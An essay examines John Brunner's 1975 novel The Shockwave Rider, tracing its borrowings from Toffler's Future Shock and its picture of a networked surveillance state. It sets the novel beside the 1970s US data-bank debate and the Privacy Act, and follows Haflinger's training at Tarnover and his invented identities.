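# The data-net society and surveillance state in John Brunner's The Shockwave Rider

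## What is The Shockwave Rider, and what did Brunner take from Toffler?

*The Shockwave Rider* is a science fiction novel by the British writer John Brunner, first published by Harper and Row in 1975. It is set in an early twenty-first-century United States that runs through a single computer network. Its hero, Nick Haflinger, is a fugitive who can give himself a new identity from any public telephone. Brunner based much of the novel on *Future Shock* (1970), a popular study in which the American journalist Alvin Toffler examined what happens to people when everything around them changes too fast. Computer researchers later took the word "worm" from the novel to describe a program that copies itself across a network.

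### Brunner and the novel

Brunner (1934–1995) published his first novel at seventeen and made his name with quick, well-made space adventures. SF Encyclopedia's *Brunner, John* counts 27 novels for the American publisher Ace Books in about six years. He also campaigned for nuclear disarmament and wrote the movement's best-known marching song. His ambitions changed with *Stand on Zanzibar* (1968), a long novel about overpopulation. According to Johnson, who presents a podcast on classic science fiction, it made him the first British winner of the Hugo Award for best novel. Three more near-future novels followed: *The Jagged Orbit* (1969) on race and violence, *The Sheep Look Up* (1972) on pollution, and *The Shockwave Rider* on the pace of change.

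Critics often call the four books the "Club of Rome Quartet", after the group behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on population and resources. Brunner's biographer Jad Smith dislikes the label. In Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Jad Smith* (2021), he points out that Brunner had written three of the books before the group drew much attention, and that Brunner objected when people treated the books as a series. It is also a simplification to assign one trend to each book, since Smith describes Brunner's method as crossing two current trends. For *Stand on Zanzibar*, Brunner combined adults who refuse to grow up with teenagers who vandalise for fun to get adults who commit sabotage as a hobby.

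*The Shockwave Rider* fits that description well. One of its two trends is Toffler's acceleration. Something else prompted Brunner to write about the other, the gathering of everybody's records into linked computers. Black Gate's *Disasterville U.S.A*, a long review of the novel, mentions a frightening conversation he had with the scientist and novelist Greg Benford about computer viruses and DARPA, the American military's research agency.

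Brunner calls the continent-wide network the data-net. People can reach it through any telephone, and it carries records, money and government business. A person's identity code represents their identity, credit and records on the data-net. A tapeworm is a program that spreads through the data-net by itself.

In chronological order, the plot begins when government scouts spot Haflinger, an unwanted and very gifted child, and bring him to Tarnover, a secret centre that trains children like him. He feels at home there until he discovers that its scientists are producing deformed children in genetic experiments. At 22 he steals a 4GH code, which is reserved for people allowed to live without surveillance, and escapes. For six years he lives under a series of invented identities, including a church pastor and a computer consultant. While working as a consultant, he meets Kate Lilleberg, a student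 who realises that he is playing a role. When he learns that a man from Tarnover is coming to his employer's offices, he collapses, and Kate takes him to California. They settle in Precipice, a small cooperative town that runs Hearing Aid, a confidential telephone listening service. After gangs raid the town, he hits Kate, leaves in remorse, and reveals himself by crippling an opponent in a televised fight. He is returned to Tarnover, where an official named Paul Freeman questions him for weeks and comes to agree with him. Government agents have meanwhile abducted Kate, and Freeman helps them both escape. Haflinger then releases a tapeworm that publishes the government's secrets, and Americans are to vote on what should follow.

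Brunner tells the story out of order, opening with Haflinger already recaptured, drugged and wired to monitors while his questioners make him relive his years outside. Chapters alternate between those past scenes and his arguments with Freeman, which fill about half the book by Black Gate's estimate. Fantasy Literature's *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner* identifies a third layer of stray thoughts, quotations and commentary that Brunner scatters between the scenes. The reader knows from the start that Haflinger will be caught, and sees the society through both his life in it and his arguments about it with a loyal official.

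The story's date is approximate. Black Gate puts it around 2020, and Miller (2026), in *OMAC YOUR ENTHUSIASM (20)*, says "around the 2020s". A Slashdot reviewer placed it about forty years after Brunner wrote the novel, or roughly 2015.

It is also unclear which text people have read. Goldman (1978), in *John Brunner's Dystopias*, reports that Brunner wrote to the editors of reviews and fan magazines to complain that the Harper and Row edition was "severely mutilated". Goldman adds that Ballantine reprinted the damaged text in paperback. The bibliographer L. W. Currey disagrees about the paperback. Author Wars' *The Shockwave Rider*, a catalogue record of the 1975 hardback, cites him for "unauthorized editorial changes", but the Author Wars record of the March 1976 Ballantine paperback cites him as saying that it was the first edition with the text Brunner had authorized. Goldman writes that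 the British editions "presumably" differ, which suggests he had not compared editions, so Currey is probably more reliable on this point.

### Toffler's argument

Toffler wrote that he coined "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article, for the stress people suffer from "too much change in too short a time". He may not have been the first to use the phrase, since *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* (Gioia) traces it to a 1963 talk by the educators Charles Weingartner and Neil Postman. But Toffler built a theory on it, modelled on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a country where yes may mean no and a fixed price is negotiable. Future shock is the same loss of familiar cues at home. *Future Shock by Alvin Toffler* (Westfahl, 2022) notes in summarising the argument that, unlike a traveller, someone whose own society has changed cannot go back.

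Toffler complained that most research on change looked at where it was taking people and ignored how fast. He thought the speed of change did harm regardless of its direction, because people can respond only at a limited pace and the gap between that pace and the world's was growing.

Toffler grouped the pressures under three headings: transience, novelty and diversity. Transience is the rate at which a person's relationships with things, places, people, organisations and ideas turn over. He compared this to a grocery, where milk turns over faster than canned asparagus. In the past, people's relationships turned over slowly, like the asparagus. In one example, he sent his twelve-year-old daughter to a supermarket a few blocks away, and she came home saying that it must have been torn down. She had looked on the wrong block, but demolition seemed the natural explanation to a child in 1960s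 Manhattan. Novelty, in Westfahl's summary, is the steady arrival of unfamiliar technologies, experiences and kinds of family. Diversity is an excess of choice among products, social groups and ways of life. Toffler argued that past a certain point people can no longer adapt, and he expected millions to reach that point before the end of the century.

Toffler wrote that readers should put "probably" before every "will" in his predictions, and that in work on the future it mattered more to be imaginative than to be entirely right. This is similar to the freedom a novelist has, and Brunner used it in writing The Shockwave Rider.

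### What Brunner borrowed

Cook's *Internet privacy as seen from 1975* reproduces Brunner's printed acknowledgement that the novel "derives in large part from Alvin Toffler's stimulating study Future Shock". Toffler praised the novel in turn on its 1978 Del Rey paperback, recalling that Brunner had told him of the plan beforehand and that he had doubted whether anyone could carry it out. Mayer, in *Shockwave Rider*, calls *Future Shock* the novel's "template". The novel follows Toffler's book closely in some places and loosely in others.

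The novel is closest to Toffler in the plug-in lifestyle, the habit of moving often and slotting into an interchangeable job, home and set of friends. Toffler's chapter on places is titled "The New Nomads", and the image of plugging in appears in his chapter on things. There he describes the architect Cedric Price's plan for a mobile university whose apartments would be steel modules that a crane could lift and plug into permanent building frames. Toffler called the principle modularism, in which making the parts easy to replace helps the whole structure last longer. His chapter on people is titled "The Modular Man". In Brunner's America, people are the modules, and they plug into corporations and the data-net. Brunner also suggests why some people "hunger, even rage for change", a question Toffler raised in his introduction but could not settle. The novel's plug-in people tell themselves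 that all change is good, but each move leaves them as dissatisfied as the last, so they move again.

The splintering of society in Brunner's novel has a counterpart in Toffler's chapter "A Surfeit of Subcults", which has sections on "The Youth Ghetto" and "Tribal Turnover". Toffler treats subcults as a form of diversity, one of the areas in which people have too many choices. Brunner's groups are harsher, and fewer of their members chose them. An earthquake has destroyed the San Francisco Bay Area and killed millions, a depression has followed, and Americans have divided by religion, ethnicity and class, with teenage gangs, called "tribes", among the most violent groups. Poverty and ruined cities caused much of this division, along with change itself.

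Brunner reverses one of Toffler's ideas in Haflinger's childhood. *Future Shock* has a section called "Bio-Parents and Pro-Parents", which separates having children from raising them as a profession, and another called "Rent-a-Person", which Kirkus Reviews listed in 1970 among the book's "sure-fire scare topics". In Brunner's novel, Haflinger is a rented child, a "rent-a-kid" who passes through the homes of a series of couples too mobile to settle down and start their own families. By the time Tarnover finds him, he has already had the training that Toffler named in another section heading, "Training Children for Turnover". This partly explains why he is so good at becoming someone else and why a secret school could feel like home.

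Overload, the mental collapse that many of Brunner's characters suffer, comes almost directly from Toffler's definition of future shock. APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015) reproduces that definition: the physical and mental distress that sets in when change overloads a person's physical capacity to adapt and his ability to make decisions. Symptoms include anxiety, violence, apathy and withdrawal. Most people in the novel, including Haflinger, take tranquilizers. But Haflinger's worst collapse comes when he hears that Tarnover's man is on the way, and it has little to do with the amount of information or the number of choices he faces. Brunner thus adds the fear of being found as a second cause of Toffler's illness.

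People may not really break down in this way. The futurist writing in APF Compass thinks they have proved more adaptable and resilient than Toffler forecast, and Gioia argues that the opposite of Toffler's prediction came true.

The origin of the Delphi pools, in which the public bets on coming events and social trends, is less certain. The name points to the Delphi method, a forecasting technique from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's. The pools connect to Toffler through a remedy he proposes in the final section of his last chapter, "Anticipatory Democracy", which Westfahl summarises as bringing all members of society together to discuss and decide on their future goals. Brunner's pools also encourage everyone to think about the future, but the government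 adjusts the odds.

### The title, and what Brunner added

On its first pages, Toffler's *Future Shock* divides people by their response to change. Some "crest its waves joyfully", while multitudes resist or flee. The title of Brunner's novel combines this image with Toffler's title, and SF Encyclopedia's *Toffler, Alvin* describes it as a homage. A line from the London *Daily Express*, printed on the paperback of *Future Shock*, had already said that Toffler had sent "something of a shock-wave" through Western society, but nothing shows that Brunner had the line in mind.

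Haflinger explains the image during his interrogation, while arguing with Freeman about what wisdom is. He says a clever person can do a great deal, but only a wise one can "make a right judgment in an unprecedented situation". A wise person would never need to recover from the plug-in lifestyle in a mental hospital, and would move through the confusion "as a dolphin rides the bow wave of a ship". A ship pushes a ridge of water ahead of its bow, which carries a dolphin in the right position along with little effort. The dolphin stays ahead of a ship that would otherwise run it down, and in Haflinger's telling it enjoys itself. Haflinger is describing an ideal, and he has had at least two breakdowns himself.

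Tarnover wants such people as well. Black Gate describes Tarnover's aim as producing someone immune to future shock and using that person as a weapon, in a world where a contest for genius, the brain race, has replaced the arms race. Brunner departs here from Toffler, who blamed hardly anyone for the failure to adapt. Toffler was appalled by how little was known about adaptation, even by the people who bring about great changes, and he described politicians and managers as sincerely puzzled when others resist. Brunner asked who benefits from the confusion. Corporations do, because they want staff who will move at short notice and have no local ties. As Black Gate reads the novel, the government benefits too, because a divided, restless and unsettled population is easier to control.

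Brunner also added surveillance and personal files, which do more harm in the novel than speed does. None of the twenty chapter titles in *Future Shock* refers to either. Goldman quotes an exchange in which Haflinger tells Freeman that people feel ignorant and that the stock excuse is that there is too much to know. Freeman replies that this is true. Haflinger agrees, but he thinks the growing awareness that "data exist which we're not allowed to get at" does far more damage. Goldman treats this as the root of the distrust in Brunner's America. A person's rank determines what they may know, so nobody can tell whether a neighbour got ahead by skill or by access to a restricted file, and nobody has a reason to share anything.

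This complaint does not depend on Toffler's psychology. Even if the critics are right that people can absorb far more change than he believed, a well-adjusted population would still be exposed to anyone who can read and alter its files. Harper and Row advertised the novel more on the fear of such exposure than on the pace of life. On the dust jacket, which Cook reproduces, the publisher tells readers that someone, somewhere, knows something they wanted to keep secret, "and you stand no chance of learning what it is".

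## How does the data-net govern people?

Much of life in the novel passes through one network, and the dust jacket's warning depends on this. In *The Net Before the Net* (Reactor, 2013), the novelist Jo Walton describes the single code that each person keys into a telephone as their "identity, credit and everything else". People can hardly spend money or use a service without adding to the records linked to their code.

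Much of what the data-net does is useful to the people it governs. Gimon's *Heroes of Cyberspace* quotes a passage in which Brunner points out that the computers that catch tax cheats also help an ambulance arrive with the right type of blood. The drawback, he adds, is that total strangers can work out confidential facts by combining pieces of information.

Money, services and reputation all depend on one code, so an enemy who damages the code damages all three. Brunner's characters call this devaluing, or "DV", and they dread it. Haflinger faces it while posing as a pastor. He insults and curses a man from Anti-Trauma Inc., a company whose business is to "normalise" children, and the man takes revenge by releasing a program meant to ruin the church by cancelling its utilities. The network acts on the instruction without requiring proof or a court ruling. Haflinger gets away by keying new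 codes into a telephone, and he sends out a second program to destroy the first. A real pastor with only one code would have had to protest his innocence while the church had no power.

### Rule by record and fear

Most of Brunner's characters feel that someone could break into their data and overturn their lives in an instant. They also believe that the network holds more information about them than they have themselves. Even Kate's mother, Ina Grierson, a top executive at Ground to Space Industries, one of the giant "hypercorps", is as prone to paranoia as her most junior staff.

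Dependence adds to the fear. The Bay Area earthquake left millions of people living on government handouts. Many others take tranquilizers to keep working, and broadcasters entertain them with live gladiatorial fights in which people die. Black Gate's reviewer also reads the novel as suggesting that news media work with the powerful to keep citizens unsettled. Walton remarks in Reactor that even this dystopian America has a public health service and a safety net.

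According to Haflinger, the principle behind all this is that governments survive on threat and trauma, and that the easiest people to rule are "weak, poor, superstitious, preferably terrified of what tomorrow may bring" (quoted in Glenn Russell's 2026 blog review, *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner*). Officials still use force, but mainly against people they cannot control through records. Government agents abduct Kate, and they may have encouraged the gangs that raid Precipice.

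Haflinger also says that organised crime was the only power base that could keep "the old style of government" going. In the novel, government and organised crime have merged, and a small group runs the country for its own benefit. Brunner wrote soon after the overthrow of President Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973 and Richard Nixon's resignation in 1974, and he uses both as evidence. He presents Nixon as a failed attempt by organised crime to capture the presidency, and Allende as an example of what happens to a leader who crosses multinational companies. The Nixon claim goes well beyond what the Watergate investigators found, which was burglary, hush money and obstruction of justice. But it gives Brunner's rulers crimes to hide, and so a strong motive for secrecy.

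### Who is allowed secrets

In theory, everyone has access to the data-net, "given a dollar to drop into a pay phone", in a phrase that Gimon quotes. In practice, a person's classification determines which files they can open. Anyone with a high enough rank can look into ordinary people's lives, while officials and corporations can lock their own records away. The company Anti-Trauma, for example, seriously harms many of the children it treats and spends a great deal of money and time covering up its failures, so parents thinking of using it cannot find out about them.

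Companies also hide things from each other. When Haflinger joins Ground to Space Industries as a consultant, he expects to be told to break into a rival's research on "olivers", electronic doubles that would save their owners the strain of dealing with everyone they know.

Haflinger says that the data-net has "wished on most of us a brand-new reason for paranoia". He and Freeman disagree about why people feel ignorant. If Freeman is right that there is simply too much to know, people need better teaching or better ways to search. Neither would help if Haflinger is right that the missing facts are in files someone has closed. Paranoia is a fairly reasonable response to closed files, since people who cannot see them cannot rule out the worst.

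Goldman calls this graded access a caste system. In his account, a high classification practically guarantees success because it brings early knowledge of business, social and political trends. He also traces distrust to this system, and that distrust makes people lose the habit of talking over their problems.

This is a good account of how secrecy can harm people unconnected to the government, but Goldman frames it oddly. He first blames society's breakdown on the accessibility of knowledge, but the harm he describes comes from restricting it. "Caste" is also a little strong, since rank in the novel comes with a job and Haflinger began life as an unwanted child. Still, early knowledge helps people rise, and rising gives them more of it, so the ranks could harden over time.

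### The Delphi pools

The Delphi pools look like the most democratic part of the system. Boards in public places show the current odds, and anyone can bet from a telephone. The pools predict well because many people back their opinions with their own money. Haflinger has made a living from them as a "Delphi gambler".

In a passage that Gimon quotes, the government uses public betting pools both to learn what people want and to influence it. If money pours into a bet on a shorter working week, for example, the government introduces one if it is feasible. If it isn't, officials "deevee" the idea, the same slang used for ruining an identity code, and it loses its appeal.

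They also change the odds directly. Shorter odds pay less and make an event look more likely, so people start talking about it and think less about whatever the government wants to hide. This takes skill, because the bets affect one another and a clumsy change to one could drag down another that the government wanted to leave alone.

Gimon concludes that what looks like freedom is control through feedback. That is fair, though the public does get something, since the government grants the wishes it finds convenient. But people have no way to insist on their other wishes, or even to know that someone has tampered with the figures.

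In July 2003, at least one reader of the novel saw a resemblance to a DARPA project. The economist Hanson, who helped design the project, describes it in *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. Traders would have made quarterly forecasts for eight Middle Eastern countries, on matters such as military activity, political instability and economic growth. They could also have bet on combinations, such as how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there. The designers limited each bet to a few tens of dollars.

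Two senators complained on 28 July that the market would let people bet on individual terrorist attacks, and the Defense Department cancelled it the next morning. Hanson says the complaint was false, though he acknowledges that a faint sample screen on the project's website included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat.

Both schemes share the idea that betting can gather scattered knowledge. But DARPA wanted forecasts of foreign events, while Brunner's government mainly wants to know what its own citizens desire. Hanson's team ran laboratory experiments on manipulation because many people worried that false prices could mislead the market's users. In the novel, the government itself sets the false prices, which mislead the bettors.

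### Ways out of the net

A few places, called paid-avoidance zones, lie partly outside the data-net. Rebuilding the Bay Area after the earthquake would have cost billions, so the government pays people in the damaged region to live without the full range of modern technology. Black Gate describes the bargain as permission to stay off the grid in return for making no demands on the federal or state government.

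Precipice is the least known of these settlements. A few thousand people live there, in a former college town, and govern themselves through something like a town meeting. Miller quotes Brunner's description of its architecture as a mixture of "bits" of other places, including Portmeirion, a fanciful resort village in Wales, and Taliesin, the Wisconsin home of the architect Frank Lloyd Wright. The town is designed to blur public and private space. Unusually intelligent dogs, whose ancestors came from a government research project, guard the town, look after children, and can smell when someone is lying.

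Scientists connected with Precipice have also investigated the government. They studied the aftermath of the earthquake and published their findings in *Disasterville U.S.A.*, which argued that American society was collapsing and asked who might be encouraging the collapse. Opponents denounced the work as flawed and had it suppressed, treating it much like a person whose code has been devalued.

The town's main service to the rest of the country is Hearing Aid. Anyone can call it by dialling ten nines, and an operator listens while the caller talks. Some callers rant or look for sympathy, and some kill themselves during the call. At the end the operator says only, "Only I heard that, I hope it helped." A tapeworm prevents the government from listening in. Gimon suggests the government grudgingly tolerates the service because it is so important to people.

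Goldman objects that Hearing Aid cannot change the conditions that make people call. To win callers' trust, it promises never to use what they say. The operators barely speak and never show their faces, which he thinks dehumanises them. Callers return to the same life feeling better and able to bear it a little longer.

Brunner's plot supports Goldman's view. When someone calls to warn Precipice of the coming raid, Kate follows the rules and cuts the caller off. The gangs burn down the house she shares with Haflinger, and he blames her for it. Hearing Aid's silence also gives the government a reason to leave the service alone, since it calms people whom the government has made anxious. Still, Goldman may undervalue Hearing Aid, which repeatedly shows people in a country where they have stopped confiding in one another that a stranger can keep a secret.

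### The data-bank debate of the 1970s

While Brunner was developing these ideas, American officials were debating similar ones. An advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare heard more than 100 witnesses and published its findings in 1973 as *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Nothing shows that Brunner read it. He had at least one earlier source, a conversation with Greg Benford. In a comment signed with his name under the Reactor essay, Benford says they spoke in London in 1969. He recalls that Brunner had never heard of DARPA and was unsettled that an idea as promising as its computer network came from the Defense Department.

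The committee comes closest to the novel in its chapter on a "standard universal identifier", a label that would distinguish each person from everyone else in every record system. It would have to be unique, permanent and issued to the whole population, and people would need strong reasons to report it correctly. The Social Security number did not meet these requirements, partly because more than 4.2 million people had two or more. Supporters said a standard identifier might replace credit card, bank account and driving licence numbers. Brunner's identity code is very nearly such an identifier.

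The committee opposed a universal identifier for reasons that apply well to Brunner's America. It expected such a scheme to require identity cards and warned that the mere threat of confiscating a card would be a powerful means of intimidation, as the threat of devaluing is in the novel. It also feared that a person who could once have moved away and started again might become "a prisoner of his recorded past". Brunner's plug-in people move all the time, but unlike Haflinger, they generally can't leave their records behind.

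The committee worried more than Brunner did about ordinary error. One of its examples was the National Driver Register, which states consulted to see whether another state had withdrawn an applicant's licence. Computer matching produced about 5,000 possible hits a day, which staff reduced to about 500 probable ones. Roughly a quarter of those were wrong, so about 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost their licences. The committee also thought a giant national bank of dossiers was still a remote prospect, whereas something like it already exists in Brunner's America.

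To protect people, the committee proposed five principles:

- No organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
- People should be able to find out what is in their records and how organisations use them.
- They should be able to stop information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- They should be able to correct their records.
- Organisations should make sure that their data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

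Many of the committee's recommendations became part of the Privacy Act of 1974, according to *The Privacy Act of 1974*, a guide from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. The Department of Justice's *Privacy Act of 1974* explains that the law makes federal agencies publicly announce their systems of records and gives people a way to see and amend their own files. Agencies need a person's written consent to disclose a record, with twelve exceptions. EPIC adds that people can sue the government for breaking the rules, but that law-enforcement agencies can exempt themselves and other agencies have exploited an exception for "routine use".

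These rules would address only half of Haflinger's complaint. A right to see one's own file would let a devalued person find and challenge the false entry. It would not reveal Anti-Trauma's failures or a minister's bribes, because those are in other people's files. The Act would not cover Brunner's hypercorps either, because it applies to federal agencies. The committee wanted rules for private companies as well, but it did not design its rules for police and intelligence records, and it accepted that applying all of them could make such records much less useful.

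The committee thought that residents of a small town had less privacy than people in a city but could feel more confident, because they knew who was watching them and could call that person to account. This helps to explain Precipice, where shared spaces and lie-detecting dogs allow very little concealment. Its residents live under the same scrutiny as their neighbours, whereas scrutiny on the data-net is mostly one-way.

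### How accurate is the picture?

Reviewers often judge the novel by how well it predicted the future. Cook is wary of judging science fiction this way, because a writer may only be imagining a setting, but he thinks it is fair here because Brunner acknowledged a debt to a futurist. Gimon sees the novel more as a warning about the present, and the government's 1973 findings support this view.

In her 2013 essay for Reactor, Walton credits Brunner with foreseeing computing everywhere and some of its problems, and says that different parts of the book have become relevant each time she has read it. Her main example of a mistake is the "veephone", or video telephone, which she says exists but nobody wants. A reader commented that they sometimes used theirs, for long conversations or to let someone see a grandchild. Video calls have since become ordinary, so the veephone now counts as a successful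 prediction.

Black Gate's reviewer thinks Brunner got the big things right, above all that information gives more power to governments and companies than to individuals. The reviewer also finds errors in the technology, since Brunner imagined nothing like Wi-Fi and his characters have to plug telephones into desktop machines to connect.

Recent critics are mostly generous to the novel. In 2026, Russell praised the accuracy of many details and compared the olivers to a mobile phone with access to AI. Miller was astonished that year by how much Brunner wrote about networked societies, prediction markets and people who work while moving from place to place. Both list Brunner's successes without looking for failures, so their praise is weak evidence of his overall accuracy.

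Johnson is more critical in *Computer fugitive*. He agrees that Brunner foresaw the threats to privacy and security, as well as people's wish to take on different identities online. But he thinks Brunner was naive to hope that people could disentangle themselves from the network, given how closely companies and governments watch today's internet. This is a fair criticism of Precipice, though Brunner's characters can leave the network only where an earthquake has destroyed the infrastructure and the government would rather pay them than rebuild.

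Gerald Jonas gave the harshest judgement when the book was new, in a *New York Times* review in July 1975. He thought Brunner was trying to write a slice of life from a future society, but argued that because Brunner had chosen the social details arbitrarily, "the entire fictional edifice collapses like a house of cards". Walton, by contrast, admires the novel's worldbuilding.

Jonas has a point about some of the details, particularly Precipice, which depends on a convenient disaster and extraordinary dogs. The data-net is much more plausible. When every service relies on one code and some people can read or change the data behind it, everyone else becomes fearful and dependent. The HEW committee predicted similar effects without relying on fiction. Even without the novel's televised gladiators, a ruined identity code would do the same damage.

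## What is Tarnover, and how does Haflinger keep changing who he is?

Haflinger can survive a ruined code because he knows how to write himself a new one. He learned how at Tarnover, one of several secret centres where the American government tries to exploit genius. In a passage that Mayer reproduces, Brunner names two others, Crediton Hill and a place in the Rocky Mountains that Haflinger knows only by its code name, Electric Skillet. More are scattered between Oregon and Louisiana. Brunner says the centres descend from the think tanks of the mid-twentieth century, but only in the way that a modern computer descends from Herman Hollerith's punched-card machine.

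### The brain race

Every superpower in the novel has centres like Tarnover, and so do many smaller countries. They have been competing in the brain race for decades. Skilled analysis, backed by the threat of force, has replaced military and economic strength in deciding rivalries between countries. A 2008 review of *The Shockwave Rider* on the website Cyberpunk Review opens with the book's joke that a "legs race" came first, followed by the arms race and then the brain race, and that with luck "the final stage will be the human race".

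Officials have a respectable argument for Tarnover. According to Jorge Codina's 2004 review of *The Shockwave Rider* for the Libertarian Futurist Society, the school's stated purpose is to achieve wisdom, and "wise" leaders have already emerged in China, Brazil, Korea, Ghana and the Philippines and are making great progress with their countries' problems. If a school can teach that kind of wisdom, a government that doesn't try may fall behind.

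Codina thinks Tarnover's real work is training captive genius. A Goodreads reader of *The Shockwave Rider* quotes a similar complaint from the novel, that the people in charge have kept the attitudes of the arms race. Someone with those attitudes sees a gifted child as a weapon that a rival might otherwise acquire.

Tarnover's school recruits gifted children and trains them to serve the state. Its laboratories try to produce talent genetically, and the staff study the deformed children that result, then dispose of them. Haflinger was a pupil for years before he found out about the laboratories.

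### From star pupil to defector

Accounts of Haflinger's early childhood differ. Miller writes that the government took him in as a twelve-year-old orphan, and Black Gate also calls him an orphan. Johnson writes that a series of families took him in more or less as a lifestyle accessory, which best fits Brunner's term "rent-a-kid". Other summaries describe parents who stopped caring about him when he was small. In all of these accounts, nobody kept him for long.

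Before Tarnover, Haflinger attended ordinary schools, where gangs picked on pupils who seemed intelligent, according to Cyberpunk Review. Codina describes the novel's public schools as warehouses that keep adopting new theories of education without teaching anything. A teacher noticed Haflinger's ability, and Tarnover recruited him. There he met people like himself for the first time and felt at home. Fantasy Literature puts the school's cost to taxpayers at three million dollars a year.

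The experiments ended that. Shenoy (2018), in *John Brunner's The Shockwave Rider*, stresses Haflinger's horror at them, which Haflinger later turns into a general principle. If absolute evil exists, he says, "it consists in treating another human being as a thing". Goodreads' *The Shockwave Rider Quotes* includes another passage from the novel, about people who can suffer but don't believe that others do. They report that "the subject exhibited a pain response", never that "we hurt her". Their wording leaves out who caused the pain and reduces the girl or woman who felt it to a subject.

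Haflinger objects on principle to Tarnover's school as well as its laboratories, because Tarnover decides what its pupils are for and values them for what the state can get out of them. The pupils are safe, well taught and much better off than they were outside, so closing the laboratories and keeping the classrooms would answer his objection if it were only to cruelty. Black Gate also reads his defection as a refusal of plans that he thinks betray his talents.

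Still, Haflinger's own life makes Tarnover hard to dismiss, because the school at least spent public money on him. In another quotation on the Goodreads page, Brunner asks whether a society can be on the right lines if one of its most gifted people has no better career than crime unless the public spends millions a year on him.

### How he rewrites himself

After deciding to leave Tarnover, Haflinger studied data processing and stole a 4GH code. The code is ideal for a fugitive because the data-net is already set up to exempt the code's users from surveillance.

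With the code and a touch-tone telephone, he can change his identity in a few hours. He first uses tapeworms to remove traces of the old identity from the data-net, then enters records for the new one, all through the telephone's keypad. One of his handlers at Tarnover compares him to a pianist who can play whole sonatas and concertos from memory. A commenter on Slashdot's review of *The Shockwave Rider* remembers the feat as entering 40,000 characters without a mistake.

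In his Slashdot review, Duncan Lawie observes that nobody in the novel's world is more than the sum of their computer records. An employer or landlord who doubts Haflinger will look him up and find the records he wrote himself. The plug-in lifestyle also helps him, because people are used to strangers who arrive from another city and start a new job.

Besides taking on a new identity in the data-net, Haflinger has to act the part, with the right opinions, manners and skills. Miller quotes a list of his roles that includes "utopia designer, lifestyle counselor, Delphi gambler", computer-sabotage consultant and "God knows what else besides".

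If officials discover the stolen code and cancel it, Haflinger loses both his protection and his means of escape, and he may not know until he next tries to use the code.

### Lazarus and Locke

The first of Haflinger's identities that readers meet is Arthur Edward Lazarus, owner and minister of the Church of Infinite Insight in Toledo, Ohio. As Lazarus, he insults Fluckner, the man from Anti-Trauma. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (Cross, 2019), a message to a mailing list on the history of the Unix operating system, reproduces the passage in which Haflinger works out what Fluckner has done in response.

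Fluckner has released a tapeworm, and Haflinger guesses that it begins with a "denunciation group" taken from a major corporation. This part presumably makes the accusation that leads the church's suppliers to cut it off. The rest makes the program hard to remove by moving it to a different junction in the network whenever anyone keys in Lazarus's credit code. A victim would keep using his code to pay bills or find out what was wrong, and each attempt would help the tapeworm evade anyone trying to remove it. Removing one can take days, and sometimes weeks.

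Haflinger almost laughs when he recognises the attack, because it is one of the oldest tricks he knows. He counters it with his own tapeworm and soon stops being a minister.

He next becomes Sandy Locke. On holiday he meets Ina Grierson, an executive at Ground to Space Industries (G2S), and becomes her lover. Black Gate describes the friendship as deliberate. Haflinger wants to use the company's computers, which can reach restricted parts of the data-net, to check whether his 4GH code is still safe. G2S hires him in Kansas City as a "systems rationalizer", roughly a systems analyst in 1970s terms.

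Haflinger took this job to make sure that he was hidden, but Codina considers it the first of the mistakes that lead to his capture. As Locke, he does well enough for G2S to consider him for a permanent post, and the company invites someone from Tarnover to sit on the interview board.

### What the changes cost

One Goodreads reviewer describes the identity changes as mentally and physically taxing. TV Tropes, a catalogue of storytelling devices, lists two overloads in Haflinger's story, the first when he learns who will be at the interview and the second after the raid on Precipice. Fantasy Literature calls him "anything but a man in control of himself", although he can control almost any record in the country.

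Toffler, praising *The Shockwave Rider* on its paperback cover, called Haflinger "a hero with transient personalities". In *Future Shock*, transience affected a person's surroundings, but Haflinger changes his own identity as well. Another of the lines on Goodreads is "I'm myself, not a label", yet he has lived under a series of assumed identities for six years.

He also keeps giving himself away. His work at G2S is too good. He attracts attention in the first Californian settlement where he and Kate stay, and they have to move on to Precipice. He even volunteers for the televised fight that reveals him to the authorities, when a gang leader's father challenges all comers. One explanation is that he is tired of being unknown, since his best work consists of erasing the evidence that he did it, so nobody can admire it. This is simpler than the explanation of some readers, who see something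 close to a death wish in his behavior.

Haflinger mostly uses his skill to disguise himself. The main exception is the stronger tapeworm he writes in Precipice to protect Hearing Aid. He calls it "a pure masterpiece" and says it was the first time he had used his talent for others without being asked or caring about a reward. He says he finally understood how an artist can get high on creating something.

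### Kate Lilleberg

Kate, Ina's daughter, is 22, the age at which Haflinger left Tarnover. She has been a student in Kansas City for years, which lets her stay in one place while everyone else moves. She keeps a tame cougar called Bagheera, which her father bred during his research into intelligence. He gave up that research when he found that the government was using it to produce animals for the military, and he died soon afterwards. Kate had promised him she would look after the cougar. She has therefore already known someone who gave up the kind of work that Haflinger fled.

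Kate realises that Sandy Locke is a performance. Database checks haven't revealed this because Haflinger wrote the entries himself and made sure that they agreed, but Kate notices in person that he doesn't fit the part. Brunner attributes this to a natural wisdom that lets her see past surface patterns. She is a student who has never been to Tarnover, which spends millions trying to teach wisdom.

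Haflinger is disturbed and fascinated. When he collapses at the news about the interview, he goes to Kate, confesses that he is not who he seems, and asks for help. This is a risk, because his safety has depended on telling nobody anything. Goldman describes him learning to trust her with his thoughts, fears and hopes.

### The interrogation

After Haflinger is recaptured, Tarnover treats him just the way he objected to. According to SFcrowsnest's *The Shockwave Rider by John Brunner (book review)*, his captors remove all his body hair except his eyelashes before a machine extracts his memories for the Federal Bureau of Data Processing. Between sessions, they wake him and Paul Freeman argues with him.

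The machine can retrieve what Haflinger did, but his captors also want to know why their best pupil left. Freeman is a good choice to question him. He is 39, has believed in the program all his adult life, and was trained at Electric Skillet, which works on weapons and defence strategy. He was also the Tarnover representative Haflinger was supposed to meet at the G2S interview.

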